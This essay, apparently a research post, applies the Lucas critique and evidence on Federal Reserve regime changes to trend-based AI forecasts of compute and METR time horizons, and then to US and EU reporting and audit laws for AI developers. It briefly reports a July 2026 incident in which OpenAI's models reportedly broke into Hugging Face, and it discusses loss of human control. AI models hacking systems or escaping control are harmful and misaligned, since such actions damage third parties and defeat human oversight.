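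Rudebusch considered the two middle rows realistic and the changes there moderate. They are also hard to detect. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, estimated a similar equation on 32 years of quarterly US data, and the standard error of the interest rate effect was 0.038. The difference between estimates from the two halves of such a sample would have a standard error of about 0.076. In the "somewhat" row, the effect of past inflation shifts by 0.075, or about one standard error. By this rough calculation, an ordinary test would detect that shift about one time in six, and the shift in the "more" row about half the time.

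In the main experiment, Rudebusch used a model estimated on US data and several published estimates of how the Fed's rule had changed. He generated many artificial histories, fitted a standard model without expectations to each, and tested it for breaks. He reported "a remarkable resiliency to policy rule shifts", and the result held when he varied how far people look ahead. In some versions of the model, making people more forward-looking did not produce larger breaks.

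The apparent stability of US relationships is therefore what Lucas's theory predicts for policy changes of this size, and isn't evidence that people ignore the policy rule. Rudebusch also noted that John Taylor reached a similar conclusion in 1989 by simulating a model under fixed and floating exchange rates. Switching between those regimes is a much bigger change than responding more strongly to inflation, so Taylor's result favours the explanation that the relationships are not very sensitive to policy over the explanation that the regimes were similar. However, the result comes from a simulation rather than from historical experience.

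A shift that is too small to detect can still matter to an adviser. In the "somewhat" row, suppose inflation is 5 points above normal. The coefficient from the weak rule implies that this raises output by 0.24 percent in the next period, while the correct coefficient for the strong rule implies that it lowers output by 0.13 percent. When inflation is close to normal, the difference is negligible.

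### Are deeper models more stable?

Lucas's remedy was to model people's decisions explicitly and estimate the "deep" parameters of tastes and technology, which a new policy should not change. Estrella and Fuhrer argued that these parameters could be just as unstable as reduced-form ones, because an economist may misdescribe what people want, what constrains them or how they form expectations. The estimated parameters then reflect the model's errors and change with policy.

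To test this, they first had to establish when policy had changed. They estimated a rule for the Fed's interest rate on data from 1966 to 1997, in which the rate responds to inflation, output and its own past values. When they fitted the rule only to data up to the third quarter of 1979 and used it to predict later rates, the typical error rose from 0.77 to 1.85 percentage points.

Formal tests gave much weaker results. One test, similar to this prediction exercise, found a break in 1979 with a p-value of 0.046 in the simpler version of the rule and 0.078 in the fuller one. If the rule had not changed, an apparent break that large would turn up about 5 or 8 percent of the time. A second test gave p-values of about 0.2 and 0.26. Neither test found a break in 1982 or in 1987, when Greenspan took over. Estrella and Fuhrer assumed that policy had changed in 1979 anyway, because they knew the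 history.

That decision is sensible, but it shows how little we can expect statistical tests to detect. The Fed changed its procedures publicly, and the change in its interest rate was obvious on a chart, yet one of the two tests did not detect it. A change in how households respond to the Fed would be smaller and much harder to see.

Estrella and Fuhrer then compared forward-looking and backward-looking versions of two standard equations. The Phillips curve relates inflation to how busy the economy is, and the IS curve relates output to interest rates. The forward-looking versions came from recent theoretical work. The backward-looking ones used only past values, much like the equations of a VAR.

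The backward-looking equations explained 81 percent of the variation in inflation and 90 percent of that in output, while the forward-looking ones explained none. The gap is large, although Estrella and Fuhrer acknowledged that the comparison is a little unfair because they estimated the two kinds of equation by different methods. They concluded that some forward-looking models may also be less stable than better-fitting backward-looking models.

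This undermines the view that adding expectations to a model protects it from the critique, but it doesn't show that Lucas was wrong about how people behave. If a model describes their decisions badly, its parameters aren't deep, and Lucas gave no reason to expect them to stay constant. When a proposed policy resembles past ones, an adviser may still do better with a good summary of past behaviour than with a poor model of decisions. Estrella and Fuhrer themselves warned that stability across past policy changes does not guarantee stability across future ones.

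### Did US policy switch regimes at all?

Another possible explanation for the weak evidence for a break in 1979 is that the Fed's rule hardly changed. Sims and Zha (2005) tested this in *Were There Regime Switches in U.S. Monetary Policy?*, using monthly US data from January 1959 to March 2003. Their model has the same kinds of variables as Leeper and Zha's VAR, and similar assumptions about which of them the Fed can respond to within a month.

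In Sims and Zha's model, the economy switches at random among several states. They compared versions that differ in what can change between states. In the first, only the sizes of the shocks change, while the Fed's rule and private behaviour stay the same. In the others, the coefficients for the Fed's rule, the private sector, or both change too. If the rule had changed and people had responded as Lucas described, the version in which everything changes should fit the data best.

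The table gives their measure of fit, rounded to whole numbers. The measure penalises unnecessary parameters. It is a logarithm, so a difference of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring version. A model in which nothing changes scores 12,998.

| Number of states | Only shock sizes change | Fed's rule changes too | Private behaviour changes too | Everything changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
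| 2 | 13,346 | 13,383 | 13,281 | 13,309 |
| 3 | 13,434 | 13,446 | 13,381 | 13,427 |
| 4 | 13,467 | 13,480 | Far lower | Far lower |
| 9 | 13,544 | Far lower | Far lower | Far lower |

The best version has nine states, and only the sizes of the shocks change between them, while all coefficients stay the same. It beats the best version with a changing rule by 64 points. In this version, the Fed kept its old rule in 1979 but departed from it, with policy shocks about 12.6 times as large as in the calmest state.

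The result depends on allowing many states, though. With two, three or four states, the version in which the Fed's rule changes fits better than the one in which only shock sizes change. Sims and Zha acknowledged that the versions with changing private behaviour may have scored poorly because they have so many parameters. Each additional state adds dozens of coefficients, and some states last only a few years, so the scores overstate the evidence against a change in private behaviour.

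Larger shocks are also a new regime, and Lucas's household would respond to them by relying less on its latest income as a signal. Sims and Zha found little sign of such a response in the economy as a whole. This is some evidence for low sensitivity, because a twelvefold increase in policy shocks is a large change.

Sims and Zha used the version with four states and a changing rule, the best of those in which any coefficient changes, to see how much the changes mattered. One state matches most of Greenspan's time as chairman, but also most of the 1960s and the later 1970s. A second appears mainly between the early 1960s and the early 1970s, and puts more weight on money growth. A third covers Volcker's experiment with reserves. The fourth covers a few odd months, such as September and October 2001. Most of these regimes recurred, so people in the late 1980s had seen the Greenspan rule before.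 This fits Cooley and his colleagues' idea that people always allow for a return to earlier policy.

Sims and Zha then simulated the years from 1961 to 1987 with the Greenspan rule in force throughout. Inflation still rose and fell almost exactly as it had in reality. When they doubled the rule's response to inflation, inflation was much lower in the 1970s and early 1980s, but output grew considerably more slowly. The second simulation imposes a rule unlike any they estimated from the data and assumes that people would have behaved as before, so Lucas's critique applies to it in full.

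### Changing volatility and missed breaks

In an earlier version of the paper, Sims and Zha (2004) argued that economists who ignore changes in the size of shocks are likely to find breaks that aren't there. They cited Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent, who had reported important changes in policy. Once Cogley and Sargent allowed for changing volatility, their results were largely consistent with no change in the policy rule.

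Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argued that ignoring volatility has the opposite effect, and hides breaks that are real. Both can be right. In the simplest test, a statistician compares the average of some variable before and after a certain date. If the periods have n₁ and n₂ observations and the variances are v₁ and v₂, then

true variance of the difference = v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂

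variance if the statistician pools the two periods ≈ v₁/n₂ + v₂/n₁

The pooled figure in effect divides each period's variance by the other period's sample size. Suppose 80 turbulent quarters with a variance of 4 come before 40 calm ones with a variance of 1. The true variance of the difference between the two averages is 0.075, but the pooled figure is about 0.113, so the test misses too many breaks. If the average shifts by 0.7, the pooled test detects the break about 56 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a test that uses the true variance.

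Now suppose that only 12 quarters are turbulent, about as many as in Volcker's experiment, and 108 are calm. The true variance is 0.34, but the pooled figure is 0.12. A test that should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time now gives one about 24 percent of the time. Sims and Zha's warning applies to a short burst of volatility like this one, and Lubik and Surico's applies to a long turbulent period followed by a shorter calm one.

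Lubik and Surico also gave a reason why a change in policy might itself reduce volatility. Many economists think that the Fed must raise its rate by more than one point for each extra point of inflation, a condition called the Taylor principle. If it raises the rate by less, inflation can move simply because people expect it to, through the same feedback loop as in the forward guidance puzzle. Economists call this indeterminacy.

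A simple model in their paper shows how abruptly behaviour can change at the boundary. With both of its weights set at 0.5 for illustration, it is

x(t) = 0.5 × expected x(t+1) + 0.5 × expected policy(t+1) + shock

policy(t) = c × x(t) + shock

As long as c is below 1, x has only one possible path, and it simply equals its own shock. A cut in c from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore makes no difference to how x behaves. When c is above 1, x also depends on its past value, with a coefficient of 1/(0.5 + 0.5c), and on waves of self-fulfilling belief. A cut in c from 1.3 to 0.9 is the same size as the other one, but it reduces this coefficient from 0.87 to zero. (In this model it is a strong response that causes indeterminacy, whereas in monetary policy it is a weak one.)

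The sensitivity of a relationship to the policy rule thus varies, so a forecaster can't judge the danger only by how far the rule has moved. If past changes on one side of such a boundary were harmless, the forecaster still couldn't infer from them what happens when policy crosses it.

In their main simulations, Lubik and Surico assumed that the Fed's long-run response to inflation was only 0.4 in the 1970s and well above 1 after Volcker arrived. This change of rule alone could reproduce the historical fall in the volatility of output, inflation and interest rates. They fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data. Standard tests, including the super exogeneity test, seldom detected the break in the model's coefficients unless they were corrected for the fall in volatility. The same correction overturned the earlier finding of stability in actual US data.

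The result for the actual data is the strongest evidence here that a change of policy broke estimated relationships, but its interpretation depends on what caused the lower volatility. If the 1970s were more volatile because of bad luck, such as the two oil shocks, the Fed may not have caused the break. The simulations show only that policy could have caused it.

### Whether the regimes differed enough

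Much therefore depends on how weak policy was before 1979. Sims and Zha estimated that the Fed's response was very probably strong enough to rule out self-fulfilling inflation in all three of its main regimes. They attributed the contrary findings partly to policy rules that leave out the money supply, which the Fed discussed heavily in the 1970s. Leaving it out made their own model fit much worse.

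More recent work supports the opposing view that 1979 was a real change of regime. In *Empirical evidence on the U.S. monetary-fiscal policy mix*, Carlevaro, Haque and Magnusson (2025) used methods that remain reliable when the data contain little information about the policy rule. They found that monetary policy before Volcker was mostly passive, meaning that interest rates responded too weakly to inflation to satisfy the Taylor principle. Fiscal policy was also mostly passive, meaning that the government adjusted taxes or spending to keep its debt stable. This combination is consistent with self-fulfilling expectations.

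Neither answer gives much support for using old relationships to predict the effects of a drastic reform. If Carlevaro and colleagues are right about the 1970s, US policy changed fundamentally, and Lubik and Surico's tests suggest that estimated relationships changed at about the same time. If Sims and Zha are right, the relationships held, but under a policy rule that stayed nearly the same for over forty years.

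## What trend-based AI forecasts assume about policy

The main trends used to forecast AI progress go back only to 2019 or 2020, so forecasters have much less history to work with than economists who study the Federal Reserve.

A trend-based forecast extends a past pattern of growth without modelling the decisions behind it. It is about the simplest kind of reduced-form relationship, because it predicts the outcome from the date alone. Policy doesn't appear in it, but the forecaster still assumes that governments will keep affecting AI development about as much as they did while the trend was forming.

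### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Among the top five models, it has grown about 10,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this growth is a straight line that rises by 0.7 powers of ten a year.

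Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4-fold to 6-fold for yearly growth. The uncertainty compounds, so a two-year forecast ranges from 16 to 36 times today's level even if the trend doesn't change.

Individual models can also be far from the trend line. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. But *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶. Some of the most capable models of 2026 therefore used at most a fifth as much compute as Grok 4.

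### The length of tasks that models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by how long a task would take a human expert. It gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve for the probability of success:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a human t minutes. α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the t at which p is 50 percent. For example, with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the model succeeds at 77 percent of 16-minute tasks and 23 percent of 256-minute ones.

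METR then plots the horizons against release dates and fits an exponential trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not build in the exponential growth.

The doubling time depends on the period. METR (2026) estimated the doubling times in the first three rows of this table in January from 228 tasks and 14 re-tested models, 11 of which had set a record. The first row also uses older estimates for three early models. The last row comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

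| Trend | Doubling time | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

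Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how quickly such a trend can mislead. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) recounts that within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the best models had horizons of about 40 hours. The forecast was too low because progress sped up, which did not require a change in policy.

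### Whose decisions produce the trends

Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute to more chips, longer training runs and better chips. Developers choose the number of chips and the length of the run, but investors have to pay for them. The cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar has bought 49 percent more chip performance each year. Together these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the actual rate, so most of the growth comes from spending. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion for the longer trend since 2010.

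Chip makers limit how far the leading AI developers can expand their computing capacity. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The leading developers have grown faster by taking a larger share. Epoch AI expects them to hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth will depend more on how fast the whole industry expands. Annual investment is already close to $1 trillion, so a further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

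Governments decide what chip makers may export, where companies may build data centres and what developers may train. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. A change in American policy could therefore change the global trend, while most other countries acting alone could have little effect on it.

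Epoch AI's dashboard describes its trends as likely to continue through 2030 and attaches no condition about policy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, less than a year away, but adds that governments could stop the companies or the companies could choose to stop. This caveat makes the extrapolation conditional on nobody intervening, but it covers only a complete stop. To estimate the effect of a milder policy, a forecaster needs to know which part of the forecast it would change.

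### Three ways a policy can spoil a forecast

A policy can force an input off its path. If a government limits the number of chips that a developer may use, a forecast of training compute fails at once. A forecast of capability may survive, as long as the forecaster replaces the old path of compute with the new one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra treats capability as depending on effective compute:

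effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose training compute and efficiency each grow 5-fold a year, so that effective compute, their product, grows 25-fold. If a law stops training compute from growing but efficiency keeps growing as before, effective compute will grow 5-fold a year, half the old speed on a logarithmic scale. This is the kind of conditional forecast that Sims recommended.

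But efficiency might not keep growing as before. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some algorithms help only in large training runs. In his made-up example, one design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A developer who can't increase the scale misses the larger gain. Earlier that month, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson had written that algorithmic progress might be much slower without growing compute. After looking at how companies probably measure that progress, he judged the effect likely to be small.

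This limits conditional forecasts, but it is separate from the Lucas critique because it would arise even if developers ignored policy. A researcher could measure it by testing the same algorithms at several scales.

The Lucas critique applies when a policy changes how developers turn inputs into capability. A company that expects a lasting limit on chips has a reason to move its researchers from building larger models to making small ones more efficient. The same number of chips then produces more capability than one would expect from past data. The company may also rush to finish its largest training run before the limit begins.

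Developers would adapt to other kinds of limits too. Epoch AI found that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and will reach about nine months by around 2027, after which extending them probably won't be worthwhile. Removing this source of growth lowers the forecast from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold. That forecast would be too low if developers compensated by adding chips faster.

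The link between inputs and capability can also shift without any policy. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models of the older kind. More recently, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed. According to Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the continuing acceleration.

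Cotra calculates that if training compute and efficiency used to contribute equally, and compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to grow three times as fast to double their combined growth rate. Efficiency depends on researchers and the compute available for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to become about nine times as productive. A conditional forecast that used the old growth rate for efficiency would therefore have been badly wrong by October 2026, whether or not a new law had passed.

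Finally, a policy can change what developers publish or what evaluators can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers only public models, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable ones. Suppose a new rule leads developers to release each model four months later, while they keep using it internally. With a doubling time of 131 days, the published trend drops almost one doubling below its old path, even though the models are still improving at the same rate.

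Confidentiality has a similar effect. METR could publish the main conclusions of its assessment of Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outside forecasters therefore can't check how much of the acceleration came from AI. A rule requiring more disclosure could cause the opposite error by revealing strong models that already existed, making progress appear to speed up suddenly.

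### Four questions to ask about an AI policy

The work on monetary policy suggests four questions for a forecaster judging whether a past trend will remain useful under a new policy.

1. How large is the policy's effect compared with past variation? AI trends have varied a good deal. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers have already planned around swings of this size.

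2. How long does it last? Small effects in the same direction add up, as they did in Leeper and Zha's simulations. If a tax slows the growth of training compute from 5-fold to 4.5-fold a year, compute is 10 percent below its old path after one year and 41 percent below it after five.

3. Has anything of its kind happened before? If developers have lived through several similar policies, a forecaster can look at how they responded. For an entirely new policy, no such record exists.

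4. Does it change what developers expect of later policy? A short delay that everyone regards as a one-off leaves their plans for next year alone. The same delay could change those plans if they take it as the start of a licensing system.

The trends can affect the answer to the last question. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart helped inspire calls for a slowdown, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. If governments become more likely to intervene as the curve rises, a developer who watches the curve will expect stricter policy before any law passes. Policy then responds to the state of the economy, as in Lucas's first equation, but nobody yet knows the rule it follows.

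### Comparing a one-month delay with a twelve-month halt

Two hypothetical interruptions illustrate how far a policy would move AI progress off its trend, compared with the usual scatter of models around that trend. In the first, every training run after the interruption happens a month late. In the second, training compute stops growing for twelve months and then resumes at the old rate. Neither is an estimate of any real policy.

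If training compute grows 5-fold a year, the delay leaves it 13 percent below its old path and the halt leaves it 80 percent below. The scatter around Epoch AI's trend is an assumption. If its standard deviation is a factor of 3, two frontier models released at the same time will typically differ in training compute by a factor of almost 5, which is plausible given the gap between Grok 4 and many Claude models. The table also shows results for a factor of 2.

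METR's data on task length allow a rough estimate of how widely models scatter around the trend. On its newer set of tasks, the horizons in minutes are 3.5 and 3.6 for two versions of GPT-4, 5 for GPT-4o, 60 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 121 for o3, 101 for Claude Opus 4, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these horizons against release date gives a doubling time of 131 days, the same as METR's own estimate for the period since 2023. The standard deviation around the line is 0.88 doublings, or about 115 days of progress.

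The task-length rows assume that capability stalls for exactly as long as compute does.

| | One-month delay | Twelve-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute compared with trend | 13% lower | 80% lower |
| In standard deviations, if the scatter is a factor of 2 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| In standard deviations, if the scatter is a factor of 3 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Task length compared with trend | 15% shorter | 86% shorter |
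| In standard deviations, using all eight models | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| In standard deviations, using only the five models from 2025 | 0.8 | 10 |

The delay is small in every row. This fits the argument in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that METR's trend is visible over several years but hidden by noise over shorter periods. The critique gives the example of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was clearly more capable, yet the two models' confidence intervals overlap substantially. If the measure struggles to register 15 months of progress, it is unlikely to show a delay of one month.

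The result for the halt depends much more on the assumptions. The five models from 2025 lie close to their own trend, while the three older ones are widely scattered. Nguyen and Fithian offer a possible reason for the scatter. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a small difference in ability can greatly change a horizon in that range, which is where all three older models fall. If algorithmic progress continued during the halt and accounted for half of all progress, the loss of task length for all eight models would fall from 3.2 doublings to 1.6.

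### Why this is not a modesty statistic

Leeper and Zha compared an intervention with the effects of past policy shocks, but the scatter in this example comes mostly from other things, such as measurement error, new algorithms and the timing of releases. To isolate the part due to policy, a forecaster would need many cases where governments unexpectedly tightened or loosened AI policy, and an estimate of what followed each one. Leeper and Zha had almost 40 years of monthly interest rates, while the AI record is a few years long and contains few policy changes, most of them unlike each other.

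Eight models are also too few to measure even the total scatter well. If the deviations follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.56 to 1.93 doublings. The value for the twelve-month halt could then be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.9, a range that includes both modest and drastic policies. Because progress has sped up, no long stretch of data comes from a single regime.

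AI policy also differs from monetary policy in a way that more data would not change. In Leeper and Zha's model, the public has to infer the policy regime from money growth, whereas AI developers can read the law. If a government imposed a one-month delay by creating an agency with the power to approve every large training run, developers and their investors would know about the agency on the first day. They might cancel a data centre planned for 2029, even though the delay would be too small to see in METR's chart.

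## Reporting and audit rules for AI developers

In the United States and the European Union, laws for developers of large AI models mostly require them to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and, in a few cases, let outsiders check their work. Developers don't need a government's permission to train these models. Such rules could change how developers behave, even though they look too mild to disturb a trend in AI progress.

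### What the rules require

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the federal government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York then adopted the same threshold.

| Rule | Who it covers | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026 |
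| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Almost the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed it | None | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

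Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also reduce risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

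The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model above the law's threshold, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger.

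California's SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model generally counts only if someone is killed or injured, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

New York has cut its law's maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to their present level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Most of the remaining duties match California's, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out some differences. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also help pay for the office that oversees them and file a disclosure statement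 before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state.

The signatories of the September 2026 Accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

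### What compliance costs

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports under Biden's order and estimated that they would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies affected. At $200 an hour, that comes to $1 million a year.

The newer laws require more. If a developer needs 20 full-time staff to comply and each costs $500,000 a year, the total is $10 million a year. That is probably an overestimate for companies that had already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

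Training costs far more than compliance. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. A run the size of Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, costs about $700 million. A developer that paid for compliance by shrinking the larger run would lose 1.4 percent of that run's compute. With compute growing 5-fold a year, that loss would put the developer about three days behind the trend. For the smaller run, the loss would be 7 percent, or about 17 days.

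Both losses are tiny compared with the usual differences between frontier models, so the rules easily satisfy the first of the four questions about an AI policy, which concerns size. On duration, the laws are permanent, but their costs don't build up as those of a lasting tax on growth would. If compliance keeps costing $10 million while the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, compliance falls from 1.4 to 0.4 percent of the training cost within a year. Developers also have experience with similar rules. They were subject to Biden's order for more than a year, and the California Legislature noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice.

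It is still unclear whether the rules change what developers expect of later policy. The low cost of compliance comes from a simple calculation that uses made-up staffing numbers. Calling the rules modest applies Leeper and Zha's test only by analogy.

Breaking the rules can cost much more than following them, at least in Europe. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of €900 million, more than the cost of a training run the size of Grok 4's. But the EU has limited capacity to find violations. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

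### Staying below a threshold

A developer could avoid some of these duties by keeping a model just below 10²⁶ operations. If it had planned a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶, it would give up 9 percent of its compute, or about three weeks of trend growth, which some companies might accept. A developer that had planned a run of 5 × 10²⁶ would give up a year of growth to save perhaps $10 million, which makes no commercial sense. Avoidance should therefore affect only runs planned slightly above the threshold.

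California's law also closes some obvious loopholes. The 10²⁶-operation threshold counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the $500 million revenue threshold includes affiliates, so a company can't get under it by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. But the definition doesn't mention the compute used to run a large model that writes training data for a smaller one, so a developer could use this method to produce a strong model that falls below the compute threshold.

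Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations is weak evidence of avoidance, even though California's threshold is the same number. Better algorithms or a shortage of chips could explain the models' compute use equally well, and the company may have chosen the figure because US rules had made it a familiar reference point. Training a single model above the threshold would also be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under the law.

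Economists usually detect avoidance by looking for bunching, meaning an unusually large number of cases just below a threshold and a gap just above it. Doing this for AI would require knowing the compute of many models to within about 10 percent. Developers seldom publish such figures, and outside estimates are too rough. Nobody has shown that developers bunch below the 10²⁶ threshold, but bunching would be very hard to detect with the available data.

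A fixed threshold can also become less effective even if no company deliberately avoids it. Critics of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that the governor vetoed, warned that it could miss small models that became dangerous through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, so a company that designs its models around the current threshold risks having to redesign them.

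### Promises that become enforceable

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A developer that breaks its own framework now risks a fine, whereas before the law it risked only its reputation. The law also prohibits these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

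The law could affect AI progress in two opposite ways. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model with dangerous hacking skills until it has strong safeguards. If the developer keeps the promise for fear of a lawsuit, the release may come months later than planned. But the law also gives careful companies a reason to promise less, and a developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

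The fine itself is a weak incentive. A company with $12 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 45 minutes, so it would rather pay than delay an important model by a month. Lawsuits by customers or investors could cost far more, and published risk assessments might help the plaintiffs prove what the company knew.

A dispute of this kind arose within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and argued that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The case shows that outsiders will read frameworks as binding promises, but not that anyone trained a model differently as a result.

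Legal worries are therefore more likely to delay releases than to slow the growth of training compute. Delayed releases would also delay METR's trend for public models.

### Will licensing follow?

None of these rules requires developers to get government approval before training a model. New York's disclosure statement asks mainly for the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, though it looks a little like a licence application. The EU has a stronger power, because its AI Office can order a provider to take a model off the market, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

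Even a small change in the chance of licensing or a halt could matter more than the cost of compliance. Suppose a reporting law raises the probability of a one-year halt in compute growth from 10 to 15 percent. The expected loss rises by 5 percent of a year, or 18 days of growth, while the compliance costs of a large run are equivalent to three days. This estimate excludes any changes developers make to their own plans.

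Developers have good reasons to expect stricter rules. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" of US policy on advanced AI. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policies.

The history of audits supports the same conclusion. California's legislators removed the independent audit requirement from SB 53 to satisfy the bill's opponents, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York removed its requirement too, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. But in July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law modelled on California's and New York's (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*), and it requires annual independent audits from 2028 (KPMG 2026, *State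 AI Safety Laws*). Two months later the six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering giving the Accord legal force.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company may have wanted to help shape rules it expected anyway.

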